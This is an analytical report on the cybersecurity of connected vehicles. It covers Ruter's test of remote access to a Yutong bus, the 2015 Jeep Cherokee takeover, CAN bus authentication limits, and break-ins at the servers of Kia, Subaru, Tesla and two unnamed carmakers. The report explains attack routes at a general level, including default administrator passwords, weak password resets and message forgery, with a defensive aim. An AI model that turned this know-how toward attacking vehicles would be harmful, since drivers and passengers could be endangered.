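An audit of a maker's procedures is of limited use to a bus operator that worries about the maker itself. Because of this concern, Ruter, the public transport authority for Oslo and the surrounding county of Akershus, tested two electric buses in 2025, a new one from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL. It put them in a mountain facility at Sandvika, outside Oslo, where the rock blocked outside signals. Bus-News gives the project's name as "Lion Cage". EVMagz reports that the test took place in the summer,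 and Ruter published the results in late October.

Ruter wanted to know whether anyone could use the buses for surveillance or control them from outside. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the cameras had no internet connection, so they could not send pictures out. However, Yutong had direct digital access to its bus for over-the-air updates and diagnostics.

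That access extended to the control system for the battery and power supply, through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that the maker could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. VDL's bus could not receive over-the-air updates, and according to ScandAsia, changing its software requires a physical connection.

The experts also found vulnerabilities in a Chinese software update platform that Yutong and other companies use. They reported them to the platform's provider, which fixed them. This finding has received less attention than the SIM card, but it is more worrying in one respect, because an outsider who broke into a shared platform might reach vehicles from several makers, even if all the makers were trustworthy. Ruter does not say what an intruder could have done with the vulnerabilities, so their severity is unclear.

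Ruter's account does not report that Yutong had ever stopped a bus remotely or tried to. It also does not describe the testers sending a stop command, or any remote access to steering or brakes. The test can't show that Chinese buses in general are riskier than European ones, because it included only one bus from each maker and one was three years older. It mainly compared a bus that accepts wireless updates with one that does not. A new European bus with the same function might give its maker similar access.

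EVMagz extends the finding to about 850 Yutong buses in Norway. That is reasonable if they have the same connection and power controls as the bus Ruter tested, but Ruter tested only one of them. If somebody stopped all 850 at rush hour, the buses would block many streets, as happened in Wuhan. But each bus would have a driver who could try to steer it to the kerb and let the passengers out.

Yutong claims that remote control of its buses is technically impossible, according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. The company says it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affect comfort, display and diagnostic functions, not the control of the vehicle. It also says it stores data from buses in the EU on Amazon servers in Frankfurt, with encryption and restricted access.

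Ruter and Yutong may partly be describing different things. Ruter examined what the connection can reach, while Yutong's rule about approval concerns how the company uses it. Yutong's claim is strong if the bus itself rejects unapproved commands. If approval is only a step in Yutong's own procedures, an employee, an intruder or a government order could bypass it. A trial in which Yutong tried to change the power controls without the operator's consent would largely show which is the case. Storing data in Frankfurt does not show that the bus rejects unapproved commands, because a command can pass through a server in any country.

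On the evidence so far, Ruter's finding deserves more weight on the narrow question of access, because its experts examined the bus, while Yutong has offered assurances but no test of its own. *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, says Ruter concluded that Yutong's buses posed a national security risk. That goes further than Ruter's own account, which reports risks that Ruter can reduce and describes its experts as optimistic.

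The remedy was fairly easy because all outside communication with the bus's critical systems passes through one connection, which Ruter can cut or protect with a firewall (a filter for network traffic). Ruter is also adding a delay so that its staff can inspect updates before they reach the bus. It plans stricter security requirements for future purchases and has asked the national authorities to help.

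Delaying updates has some of the benefits of a staged rollout, because Ruter could try each one on a single bus first. But it also delays urgent repairs, and inspecting an update file may not reveal what it does. A bus that accepts no wireless updates avoids sudden mistakes from the maker, but mechanics have to visit every vehicle to fix a defect. That may be acceptable for a few hundred buses that return to depots each night, but it would seriously handicap a robotaxi company that needs to correct its driving policy within days.

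Ruter warns that the opportunity may not last. It says today's buses have functions comparable to those of a 2016 car, and it expects the risk to grow as manufacturers add driver assistance and automation. On a self-driving bus, the update channel could provide access to the driving policy, and an operator that cut the connection might also lose remote assistance.

### The US rule on Chinese and Russian software

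The United States restricts suppliers by country. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on connected vehicles, which took effect on 17 March. The bureau argued that China or Russia could compel companies to hand over data or allow remote access to vehicles in the United States.

The rule covers software for automated driving and for the systems that connect a vehicle to outside networks, and the hardware in those connection systems. Its software restrictions took effect on 17 March 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026), which describes their status in April. From model year 2027, new vehicles sold in the United States may not contain covered software from Chinese or Russian entities unless the maker has an authorisation. Makers under Chinese or Russian control also may not sell connected vehicles of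 those model years in the country, even if they build them there. The hardware restrictions start with model year 2030, or in January 2029 for parts without a model year.

The bureau has since softened the rule. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg lists three general authorisations, which allow certain activities without a separate application. Companies can also apply for permission in specific cases.

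The rule reduces the chance that a foreign government could order a maker or supplier to stop American cars. It does not protect against accidental faults such as the one in the Jeep update, which came from a company the ban does not target, or against an intruder who steals an American maker's keys. It would not cover Ruter's buses either, because it applies only to vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). When the bureau issued the rule, it planned a separate one for trucks and buses, according to The Record.

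Banning suppliers by country is also a blunt way to limit access. A Chinese component that could not reach the driving controls would be less dangerous than an American one that could, but the rule restricts the Chinese one. The argument for the rule is that outsiders can usually find out who supplied the software but can't easily inspect millions of lines of code. Ruter's method of isolating the connection works whatever the maker's nationality, but an operator must find every connection and check again after each update.

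An exemption for older software could make security harder to maintain. Honigman's *Navigating New BIS Regulations* explains that carmakers may keep using code developed before 17 March 2026, provided that no company linked to China or Russia has modified it since. If researchers find a security flaw in such code, a repair by the original Chinese supplier would end the exemption. The carmaker would have to replace the code, obtain an authorisation or have another company repair it, and its cars might remain vulnerable in the meantime.

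## The remote takeover of a Jeep Cherokee in 2015 and later attacks on driving controls

Ruter found in 2025 that a Chinese maker could in theory stop a bus through its mobile connection. Two security researchers, Charlie Miller of Twitter and Chris Valasek of IOActive, had already stopped a car that way in July 2015. They took over a Jeep Cherokee during a test drive for the magazine Wired, without first touching or altering the car. They cut its transmission and later disabled its brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch beside the highway, according to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*.

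### How the attack worked

Carmakers had dismissed earlier research because the attackers needed to be in or near the car. In 2010, teams from two American universities stopped a car's engine and interfered with its brakes by sending messages on its internal network. Critics replied that anyone with such access could just as easily cut a cable. A year later, the same teams broke into a car remotely, but they did not name the car or publish the method in detail. Miller and Valasek then attacked a Ford and a Toyota over a wired connection, and Toyota responded that it was concerned with remote hacking. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) presents the remote attack on the Jeep as their reply.

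Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek chose the Jeep Cherokee after comparing the designs of many cars. It had many wireless entry points, a simple internal network and features such as automatic parking, which let a computer turn the steering wheel. They stress that other makers' cars were not necessarily more secure.

The attack combined two weaknesses. First, the Jeep's head unit, the touchscreen computer that runs the radio and navigation, had a service for passing commands between its own programs that also accepted commands from outside, without a password. An intruder could use it to track the car, turn up the radio or change the air conditioning, but not to operate the brakes, because a separate chip in the head unit handled the car's internal network. Second, that chip accepted altered software. Once Miller and Valasek had replaced its software, they could send messages to the brakes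 and steering.

Most of the dangerous effects worked only at low speed. The researchers disabled the brakes with diagnostic commands, which mechanics need for testing and which most of the car's computers reject above about 5 to 10 mph. Turning the steering wheel fully also required a diagnostic command, to stop the real parking computer from sending messages. Valasek and Miller warn that an attacker who could forge the car's speed reading might bypass this limit.

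Dark Reading's *Miller & Valasek* describes video of the hacked Jeep losing acceleration on a highway and slowing from 70 mph to a crawl. A driver can still steer a car that has lost acceleration, but a slow car among fast trucks is in serious danger.

The Jeep also had a defence that the Toyota lacked. When the Toyota's brake computer received conflicting messages about whether to brake, it followed whichever came more often, so an attacker could override the genuine messages by sending false ones more frequently. The Jeep's brake computer treated the conflict as a sign of trouble and switched off automatic collision braking.

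### Why one Jeep stood for a fleet

At first the researchers could attack only over the car's Wi-Fi, from about 32 metres away. They then tried the network of Sprint, the carrier that connected the cars to the internet, and were surprised to find that it did not block traffic between its customers' devices. From Pittsburgh, Valasek connected to the exposed service in the Jeep in St Louis, and any Sprint device in the country could have done the same.

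The researchers scanned the network to find out how many other vehicles had the weakness. They found vehicles that included Dodge, Ram and Chrysler models from 2013 to 2015, but did not break into them. One scan recorded 2,695 vehicles with only 21 repeats. If the researchers had been finding most of the vulnerable vehicles, they would have found the same ones more often. They used the number of repeats, and a formula biologists use to count animals, to estimate that 292,000 to 471,000 vehicles were vulnerable.

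The recall that followed covered 1.4 million vehicles. The researchers' range extends only about one standard deviation either side of the middle, but a range twice as wide would still end near 561,000. The formula assumes that every car is equally likely to appear in a scan, but a car that is switched off for most of the week is less likely to appear, which would make the estimate too low. Some of the recalled vehicles may also have been unreachable over the network.

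No driver had to click on anything, so an attacker could have written a worm, a program that spreads from one vehicle to the next by itself. If each infected car infected one more every ten minutes, the number of infected cars would keep doubling and go from one to 1.4 million in about three and a half hours. A real worm would slow down as it ran out of new cars that were switched on, but a maker would still have had only hours to respond.

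The scan found the exposed service in many models, but the researchers demonstrated control of the brakes and steering only in the Jeep. Their work therefore does not show that an attacker could have disabled the brakes on all 1.4 million vehicles at once. Different models can use different internal messages, and working out the right ones for the Ford and the Toyota had taken a year. A fleet-wide attack on radios and location data would have been fairly easy to extend from one model to another. Attacking driving controls would have needed more work for each model, though perhaps not for each car.

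Miller and Valasek told Fiat Chrysler about the exposed service in October 2014, and in May 2015 they told the company that they could reach it over the mobile network. The company released a patch on 16 July that made the car refuse incoming connections. On 24 July, three days after Wired's article, Sprint blocked the traffic that the attack depended on, and Fiat Chrysler announced the recall. From then on, an attacker had to be close to an unpatched car.

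Sprint's block was probably the more valuable measure at first, because it protected cars whose owners had not yet installed the patch. The attack could reach cars across the country through one shared network, so the defenders could stop it there, but only because the researchers had told them about it.

### From the mobile network to the brakes

A car usually has four layers between the internet and its driving controls. The communications unit connects the car to the mobile network. A gateway controls which messages pass from the outward-facing computers to the internal network. That network is usually a Controller Area Network (CAN), a standard that Bosch released in 1986. It carries messages to the controllers, dozens of small computers that each operate a part such as the brakes, the steering or a door.

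Bosch designed CAN when cars had no outside connections. *Security of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Chowdhury, Islam and Khan, 2019) explains that every controller on the network receives every message, and that messages carry no sender or recipient address. A brake controller therefore can't tell from a basic CAN message whether the collision-warning camera or a hacked radio sent it.

Putting the radio and the brakes on different networks makes an attack harder. The Jeep had two networks, one mainly for comforts such as seats and air conditioning and the other for brakes, steering and the engine. But the head unit was connected to both, so the separation did not help once the researchers controlled the head unit's network chip. A strict gateway in a separate computer would have forced them to find another flaw.

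In a fleet, however, the attacker has to find that flaw only once. The Jeep paper was the result of three years of research, but attacking a second Jeep of the same model would have taken far less work. An extra layer that is identical in every car mainly makes the first attack harder.

Message authentication can increase the work needed to attack each car. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a short tag from the message, and the receiver checks the tag with the same key. If each car has its own secret keys, an attacker who extracts them from one car can't use them on the next. The Jeep's messages had a checksum, a number also calculated from the message but meant to reveal transmission errors. A checksum needs no secret, so anyone who works out the formula can produce a valid one, as the researchers did.

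Authentication has to fit into very small messages. A standard CAN message holds at most 64 bits of data, according to *SoK*, a review of 150 papers on CAN security (Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025). AUTOSAR, an industry software standard, suggests using 24 of those bits for the authentication tag, which leaves 40 for the content.

A 24-bit authentication tag has about 16.8 million possible values. If an intruder in one car sends 1,000 forged messages a second with random tags, one is accepted on average every 4.7 hours. Across 4,000 cars attacked at once, one is accepted about every four seconds. A single accepted message will rarely steer a car off the road, and thousands of rejected messages are a good reason for a controller to raise an alarm. But a tag that is adequate for one car protects a fleet less well, so makers should choose its length for the whole fleet.

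Which controllers hold the keys matters more. CAN messages go to many controllers at once, so it is efficient to give a group of controllers one shared key. Serag and colleagues point out that a hacked controller with that key can impersonate every other member of the group. If the Jeep's head unit had held the key for the brakes, authentication would not have stopped Miller and Valasek. An authentication tag also does not show that a message is true. Chowdhury and colleagues give the example of a hacked engine controller that reports a false wheel speed, which could make the brakes come on.

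Overall, Serag and colleagues think CAN is easier to secure than its reputation suggests. They found effective defences against seven of the ten kinds of attack that forge or alter messages. Defences are weaker against attacks that silence a controller or jam the network. Only five of the 107 defence papers dealt mainly with these attacks, and several of the attacks that would work on many systems have no effective defence.

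### What researchers have reached since

In September 2016 Tesla fixed security bugs after a claimed hack of a Model S by friendly researchers, according to a Reuters headline in Fortune's *car hacking*. None of the most recent demonstrations, from 2026, repeats a full remote attack on a moving car's brakes.

The best known of these attacks involved a BYD Shark 6, a Chinese plug-in hybrid pickup, and was shown on the Australian television programme Four Corners in September 2026. Carscoops' *A Hacker Took Control Of A BYD For TV* (2026) describes how the security specialist Dan Hreszczuk locked the driver in, played loud music and operated the wipers and lights while the car was moving. He also listened through the cabin microphones. He recorded the journalist saying his iPhone's wake-up phrase, played it back through the car's speakers and got the phone to reveal contacts, including the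 Australian prime minister's number.

According to Fortify Labs' own account, *BYD Shark 6* (2026), the team had to install its software on the head unit by hand before it could control the software remotely, although all this looked remote on television. The team operated the lights and wipers by connecting a small computer to the car's internal wiring. None of these accounts reports any effect on steering, brakes or propulsion, but switching off a driver's headlights at night could still cause a crash.

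Fortify Labs says its task was to simulate the remote access that a manufacturer already has and show how somebody could abuse it, not to break in. The demonstration did this reasonably well for the microphones and locks. For the lights, it assumed the hardest step, because the computer connected to the wiring stood in for an already hacked controller. Miller and Valasek had crossed from the head unit to the internal network remotely, which the Shark 6 team did not try to do. The separation between the car's internal systems also kept the team from reaching the cameras, though the researchers are unsure how well it would hold if someone exploited another flaw.

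BYD reproduced the head unit flaw and promised an over-the-air update to remove it, according to Carscoops' *BYD Says 'Hacker' Tapped Into Shark 6 Wiring As Aussie Documentary Slammed* (2026). The company added that the driver must accept an on-screen prompt before an app can use the microphone or location. This is weak reassurance, since whoever installs the software by hand can presumably accept the prompt too. BYD also makes the sound point that tapping a car's wires affects only that car, as reported in *BYD Australia Answers Four Corners Shark 6 Hacking Claims* (Zurvas, 2026), a sympathetic account of the company's reply. The company is assessing whether its internal network needs extra checks on messages.

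The attack requires someone to sit in each car, so it is poorly suited to attacking 10,000 cars. It is still a real danger to a person with an abusive partner, which is why Fortify Labs withheld the method. The risk to a whole fleet would come from an intruder who obtained the manufacturer's own access through the backend.

Another study suggests that the infotainment system can still be a route towards driving functions. Yanbo Xu and three colleagues examined two BYD models and one from Lynk & Co, another Chinese brand. Laskov (2026) reports in *Hacking infotainment systems in BYD and Lynk&Co cars* that they manipulated driver-assistance functions by hacking only the infotainment system. Driver assistance can include steering and braking, but Laskov's short summary does not specify which functions responded or whether the researchers broke in remotely. If they did reach the steering or brakes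 that way, the Jeep's basic design problem was still present in other cars more than a decade later.

Newer networks may not solve this problem. CAN XL, the latest version of CAN, carries larger and faster messages, and engineers expect it to connect driver-assistance systems in future cars. Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) reports seven previously unknown flaws in CAN XL. The researchers, several of whom also worked on *SoK*, found that its basic rules for sending messages and handling errors keep every known weakness of the older versions. An attacker could replace messages, send different information to different systems or take a chosen computer offline.

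The attacker must already control one computer inside the vehicle, and the team demonstrated the attacks on a test bench with commercial hardware, not in a car. The study adds nothing about how to break in, but it suggests that a break-in could do more damage. The flaws are in the CAN XL standard itself, so vehicles from competing makers could share the same latent defects. Few production vehicles use CAN XL yet, so there is still time to correct the standard, and one hardware company has already released a fix.

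| Demonstration | How the attackers got in | What they affected | Driving controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep Cherokee, 2015 | Remotely, over the mobile network | Transmission, brakes, steering, locks, radio | Yes, but brakes and steering only at low speed |
| BYD Shark 6, 2026, added software | By hand, then remote control | Locks, sound, microphones, location | None reported |
| BYD Shark 6, 2026, wire tap | By hand | Headlights, wipers | None reported |
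| BYD and Lynk & Co cars, 2026 | Through the infotainment system | Driver-assistance functions | Possibly |
| CAN XL, 2026 | Assumed control of one internal computer | Messages on a test bench | No car involved |

### When nobody can take the wheel

Miller and Valasek later worked on security at Cruise, the robotaxi company. In 2018 they told a conference that self-driving cars are much less hackable than people may think but still have serious problems, according to The Register's *Say what you will about self-driving cars* (2018). They had an interest in Cruise's reputation, but few people knew more about hacking cars.

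They have good reasons to be optimistic. A robotaxi company can leave out consumer features that give intruders a way in, and it has regular access to its cars. It can also install a fix across the fleet without waiting for owners.

Several of the limits on harm in the Jeep depended on its having a driver. The Jeep's steering accepted a computer's commands mainly for parking and small lane corrections, so its designers could restrict what those commands did at high speed. A driverless car has to accept steering and braking commands from a computer at every speed it drives. It can still reject diagnostic commands while moving, but an intruder who controls the driving computer doesn't need them.

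The Jeep's response to conflicting messages, which was to switch off collision braking, is also unsuitable for driverless cars. It is sensible when a person has a foot near the pedal, but a driverless car that switched off its brakes because of conflicting messages would be in much greater danger than before. A driverless car needs a second way to brake that does not rely on the computer or network under attack. Even cars with human drivers may lack this, since the Jeep's electronic parking brake was on the same internal network as its main brakes.

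Aurora says that nobody can drive its trucks remotely. That may be true of the commands a truck normally accepts, but an intruder who replaces the truck's software can change which commands it accepts. The promise is much stronger if a separate controller, which nobody can reprogram over the network, limits what the driving computer can do.

Such a controller would probably stop the vehicle when it detected an intrusion. A stop is far better than a crash, but it is also easier for an attacker to cause. The attacker only has to trigger the intrusion detection, not learn to steer the cars, and attacks that silence controllers are among those with the fewest defences. If the attacker could do this to a whole fleet at rush hour, the result would look much like what happened in Wuhan, except that the attacker could do it again as soon as crews had cleared the roads.

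## Break-ins at carmakers' servers

Miller and Valasek had to defeat two parts of the Jeep's electronics before they could send false commands to its brakes. An intruder in a carmaker's backend can skip that work, because carmakers design their cars to accept commands from the backend. Since 2024 a small group of security researchers has described such break-ins at Kia, Subaru and two carmakers it has not named. The researchers could unlock cars, start engines and track owners' movements. The case that came closest to the driving controls happened at Tesla in 2017.

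### Why the backend is the shortest route

When an owner taps "unlock" in a carmaker's app, the phone usually sends the request to the carmaker's server rather than directly to the car. The server checks that the account is linked to the car and passes the command on over the mobile network. The car can check that the command came from the server, but not that the owner asked for it. Anyone who can log in as the owner can therefore send the same commands as the owner. Encryption and signed software don't prevent this, because the command does come from the carmaker's server.

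Besides owners, dealers have access so that they can register new customers, and call-centre staff have it so that they can help people who are locked out. An employee's account may reach any car the company has connected, rather than just the one or two on an owner's account. Anyone who controls the server that logs customers in can reach every account.

Attacking a backend also takes more common skills than attacking a car's hardware. Shah (2026), whose background is in web applications, explains in *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world* that all the hardware in a connected car depends on some service that must be reachable from the internet. Work on a backend also carries over between models, because the backend can unlock every model it serves.

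### Kia and Subaru, 2024

The server behind Kia's dealer website did not properly check who was entitled to dealer access, so outsiders could obtain it and make themselves the main user of somebody else's car. Rivera, Curry, Rhinehart and colleagues (2024) report in *Hacking Kia* that they needed only a number plate and about 30 seconds. They could also get the owner's name, phone number, email and home address, and the owner received no notice of the change.

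The researchers say the flaw affected almost any Kia made after 2013, but their list of models, which appears to cover the American market, shows that what an intruder could do varied widely. On nearly all cars from 2022 onwards, an intruder could locate the car, lock or unlock it, start or stop the engine and sound the horn, and on some models use the cameras. On most of the older affected cars, an intruder could get only the location. A Kia with the right hardware was exposed even if its owner had never paid for the connected service.

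The researchers tested the method on a locked rental car and built a demonstration tool, which they did not release. They reported the flaw to Kia on 11 June 2024. On 14 August, Kia told them that it had fixed the flaw and that nobody had used it maliciously.

In November 2024, Curry and Shah broke into Subaru's systems through a website for employees (Curry, 2025, *Hacking Subaru*). Curry had first examined the customer app and found it well secured. The employee site was much weaker because its password reset did not verify who was asking and its second login check was ineffective. Curry and Shah used these flaws to take over an employee's account, which gave them access to customers and connected cars in the United States, Canada and Japan.

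They could start, stop, lock, unlock and locate the cars, and see where each had been over the past year to within five metres. Curry found about 1,600 recorded positions for his mother's Subaru, which he had bought her on condition that he could try to hack it. The pair then unlocked a friend's car, with her permission, knowing only its number plate. She received no message that they had added themselves as users. Subaru fixed the flaw 16 hours after they reported it, and Curry writes that nobody had exploited it maliciously.

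Both companies could protect every car by changing their servers, without a recall, software update or dealer visit. Sprint's block had the same advantage in the Jeep case. But this also meant that every affected Kia stayed exposed until the company acted, and its owner could do very little about it.

### Two unnamed carmakers, 2026

*Hacking Two Automakers* (Shah and Curry, 7 November 2026) describes a break-in at the servers that handle customer logins for two car brands. Shah and Curry agreed to a request not to name the companies. Both brands' apps used ForgeRock, an identity management product, for logins in almost the same way.

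*Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the servers had an administrator console that still accepted the default password printed in the software's documentation. ForgeRock tells customers in its guide to remove or protect the console before they start using the system. The carmakers had instead relied on a firewall to keep outsiders out, but the researchers got past it.

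The researchers could then log in as any customer on the affected servers. If the customer had a connected car, they could see its location and operating data, control its door locks, and start and stop its engine. They tested the whole attack only on American accounts and cars, with the owner beside the car. The owner stayed logged in to the app throughout, and the researchers could divert its alerts to their own phone, so a victim might have noticed nothing. Both companies fixed the problem within about two hours of the report and replaced the affected passwords and keys.

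Accounts of the case give different dates because there were two separate attacks. Shah and Curry date the American attack to early 2026, and The Hacker News' *Default 'admin:admin' Server Password Helps Researchers Hack Two Automakers* (2026) specifies February. Another post by Shah, published the same day, describes an attack he and Curry worked on in July against Australian systems.

The Australian attack relied on a different weakness, an administrator's password left in code that the website sent to every visitor. The password was meant for a test system, but it gave access to the real one. Because the researchers could also bypass a firewall and a second login check was badly configured, they could start with a number plate and end up unlocking the car. The two attacks together covered Australia, the United States and Canada, although the title of Shah's post refers to access in "most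 of the world". Shah does not say whether or when the company fixed the Australian flaws.

Separate regional servers are a good way to keep an intruder in one country from reaching cars in another, but someone has to secure each region's servers separately. The earlier repairs in America evidently did not lead anyone to find the weaknesses in Australia. The shared login product created a different problem, because one set of mistakes exposed the customers of two brands at once.

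### Locks and engine start, but not brakes

In these break-ins, the researchers gained access to locks, engine start, location and personal data on a few cars that they owned, rented or had permission to use. None of them demonstrated control of steering or braking, reported stopping the engine of a car that somebody was driving, or sent a command to a whole fleet at once.

An attacker who can gain access to any car may also be unable to reach every car at once. At 30 seconds per car, the Kia tool would have taken about 35 days to get through 100,000 cars one at a time. Running many copies at once would have been much faster unless Kia's servers had slowed or blocked them, which the researchers had no legitimate way to test.

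The powers they did obtain could still do serious harm, for example by helping a thief get into a car or a violent former partner find someone through a year of location history. According to *Hacking Kia*, some of the same researchers had found flaws at more than a dozen car companies about two years earlier. Those flaws would have let an attacker locate, unlock and start an estimated 15.5 million vehicles, or disable their starters. An attacker who kept tens of thousands of parked cars in a city from starting would cause a fleet-wide failure without interfering with their brakes.

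### Tesla's "Mothership", 2017

In March 2017, Jason Hughes, who repaired and modified salvaged Teslas, reported the most far-reaching access to a carmaker's backend. The public learned of it in 2020 from Electrek's *The Big Tesla Hack*. Hughes had combined several small flaws in Tesla's network to reach Mothership, the server Tesla used to exchange commands and data with its customers' cars. Another flaw there let him impersonate any car in the fleet if he had its vehicle identification number (VIN), and he got the VINs from Tesla's own database.

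Hughes demonstrated this on the phone to Aaron Sigel, then Tesla's head of software security. Hughes, who was at home in North Carolina, asked for the VIN of a Tesla near Sigel in California and moved that car remotely. He used Summon, a feature that lets owners move an empty car a few dozen feet forwards or backwards, for example out of a tight garage.

Tesla fixed the main flaw within hours and the others within days. It paid Hughes $50,000, several times its usual maximum. Four months later Elon Musk told a meeting of US governors that a fleet-wide hack was one of Tesla's biggest concerns, and joked that someone might send every self-driving Tesla to Rhode Island.

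The account comes mostly from Hughes, who published an annotated copy of his report to Tesla. One part has some independent support, because Electrek's reporter gave Hughes the VIN of his own car and got back its exact location. The article includes no statement from Tesla about how far the access went. The headline says that Hughes gained control over the entire fleet, which fairly describes what he could reach, but he only demonstrated moving one car slowly over a short distance. He did not send a command to many cars together, and only cars with Summon could have moved at all.

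Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, later told a US Senate committee that nobody had ever taken control of the company's vehicles. He said the driving controls sit in a central layer that outsiders cannot access. Electrek's *Tesla exec tells Congress ‘no one has ever’ taken control* disputes this, citing Hughes and Keen Security Lab. Researchers at Keen, which is part of the Chinese company Tencent, operated a Model S's brakes from 12 miles away in 2016. Tesla fixed that flaw within ten days.

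According to these accounts, Moravy's answer was wrong, though his description of the design may be accurate for current cars. Hughes did not need to break into the layer that controls the wheels, because Summon was a legitimate command that the car carried out as designed. However well a maker isolates the driving controls, an intruder on the backend can still send any command the backend is allowed to send. In 2017, such a command could move a car slowly for a few dozen feet. For a driverless taxi, the allowed commands include setting the destination and often ordering the car to stop.

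| Case | Weakness | Cars within reach | Tested on | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2017 | Chain of server flaws | Any Tesla, by VIN | One car moved, another located | Main flaw in hours, the rest in days |
| Kia, 2024 | Poor checks on dealer access | Most connected Kias on the researchers' list | A rental car | 64 days |
| Subaru, 2024 | Insecure password reset for employees | Connected Subarus in the US, Canada and Japan | A relative's car and a friend's | 16 hours |
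| Two carmakers, early 2026 | Default administrator password | Any connected car with an account on the servers | American cars, with consent | About 2 hours |
| Australian systems, July 2026 | Administrator password left in website code | One brand's connected cars in Australia | Cars the researchers owned or could use | Not published |

### How common such flaws are

Curry took part in all the break-ins since 2024 and Shah in most of them. They looked for the kinds of flaw they are good at finding, so their successes are a poor guide to how many carmakers are vulnerable. Before the 2026 case, they had also examined the two brands involved and found no way to control the cars.

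Srijita Basu, Miroslaw Staron and three colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden published a study of a broader sample in *Software Quality Journal* on 12 September 2026. They searched the US National Vulnerability Database, a public list of known software flaws, for automotive entries from January 2022 to September 2024, and checked them against other security sources. *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (Öz, 2026) reports that they found 413 flaws and sorted them by the software affected, severity and the stage of development at which the mistake arose. External applications accounted for 36.2% of the flaws, chips and embedded software for 23.5%, and telematics for 14.8%.

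Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* that about 45% of the flaws had a high severity rating. Severity ratings describe what a flaw could allow, whether or not anyone has exploited it. Only 17 automotive flaws from the period appeared in the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited. Basu told Öz that many of the flaws may not be exploitable remotely or give access to driving controls, and that the study cannot establish what share of cars a hacker could reach.

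The team also scanned 20 open-source projects used in automotive software and found 827 vulnerable libraries, ready-made code that many programs share. A flaw in a popular library could affect several makers' fleets, much as the ForgeRock console did.

Basu told gHale (2026), in *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot*, that the share of flaws in apps, websites and cloud services had nearly tripled since the previous decade. In an earlier paper, *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities*, Basu and Staron (2025) searched the same database's entries from 2018 onwards for car-related words, removed irrelevant results by hand and assigned each flaw to one of eight parts of the car or its surroundings. By their yearly counts, external applications accounted for 64 of about 1,130 flaws (6%) from 2018 to 2021, and 168 of 530 (32%) from 2022 to September 2024.

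Part of that rise comes from a drop in reports about chips, from 903 to 118. Without chips and embedded software, the share of external applications rose only from 28% to 41%. Reports about external applications still increased, from 16 a year to about 61. Reports of SQL injection, an old way to make a website's database run an attacker's commands, went from 10 to 77.

The category is also broader than carmakers' servers. Basu and Staron's definition includes software for charging, parking, car rental, dealerships and insurance. If the 2026 study used the same definition, some of its 36.2% has little to do with sending commands to cars. On the other hand, the database mainly lists flaws in products that many organisations install, so a mistake on a website that one carmaker runs for itself, such as Kia's dealer site, often gets no entry. The study is decent evidence that researchers now report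 many ordinary web flaws in car-related software, but it can't show how many backends are open to a break-in.

### What UN Regulation 155 requires

UN Regulation 155 is the cybersecurity counterpart of Regulation 156 on software updates. In the European Union it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. Japan applies it too, but the United States does not.

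A carmaker first needs a certificate for its cyber security management system, the procedures it uses to find, assess and reduce risks over a vehicle's life. The certificate lasts at most three years. The carmaker must then show, for each vehicle type, that it has assessed the risks, added suitable protections and tested them. After the sale it must keep watching for attacks, deal with serious flaws "within a reasonable timeframe" and report to the approval authority at least once a year.

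The regulation covers carmakers' servers. An annex lists threats that makers have to consider, and the first group concerns servers: employees who abuse their access, break-ins over the internet, attacks that put the servers out of action, and leaks of vehicle data. Makers also have to manage risks from suppliers, service providers and their own subsidiaries, even when another company runs the login system.

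The required protections for servers, however, are general. The annex requires security controls that minimise unauthorised access, and recovery measures where a service depends on the server. It doesn't limit how many vehicles one account may command. An authority can examine a car as a finished product, but a backend changes every week, and one forgotten console can leave it exposed even when the procedures are good.

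There is little public evidence that the regulation reduces break-ins, though it has affected which models carmakers sell. Porsche, for example, stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 because the ageing design did not meet the new rules. Such withdrawals keep some poorly protected cars off the market, but they don't show whether the servers that connect to the remaining cars are secure.

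The clearest evidence against the regulation comes from Volkswagen. In December 2024 it emerged that data from about 800,000 electric Volkswagens, Audis, Seats and Skodas had been openly accessible on the internet for months, including owners' contact details and precise locations. *Connected and Exposed* (2025) identifies the source as Cariad, the group's software subsidiary. The regulation was fully in force in the EU by then, and it lists leaks from a maker's servers among the threats. However, the leak did not let outsiders send commands to the cars, and one failure can't show that the regulation is useless, since it may have prevented others that nobody heard about.

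The American break-ins are harder to interpret. Kia and Subaru both sell cars in Europe and would have needed certificates for new models there, but the Kia flaw was apparently in a system for American customers, though Subaru's employee site did give access to cars in Japan. Comparing break-ins at servers inside and outside the regulation's territory would be more informative, but carmakers send their yearly reports to the authorities and don't have to publish them.

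### Limiting what a backend can command

Carmakers can reduce the damage from a break-in by limiting how many cars each staff account can act on in a day. Curry notes that an 18-year-old employee in Texas can look up the billing details of a car in California without setting off an alarm, because such queries are part of the job. But few employees need to handle thousands of cars in a day. With a limit of 20 cars per account, an intruder would need 5,000 accounts to reach 100,000 cars in a day.

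A limit on each account fails if the intruder can create or take over enough accounts, as was probably possible at Kia and in the 2026 case. The backend therefore also needs a limit on the total across all accounts, and its usefulness depends largely on which action it covers. Suppose a maker has a million connected cars, and on an ordinary day their owners send a million app commands and make 1,000 changes to registered users or login details. The maker caps each daily total at three times its normal level.

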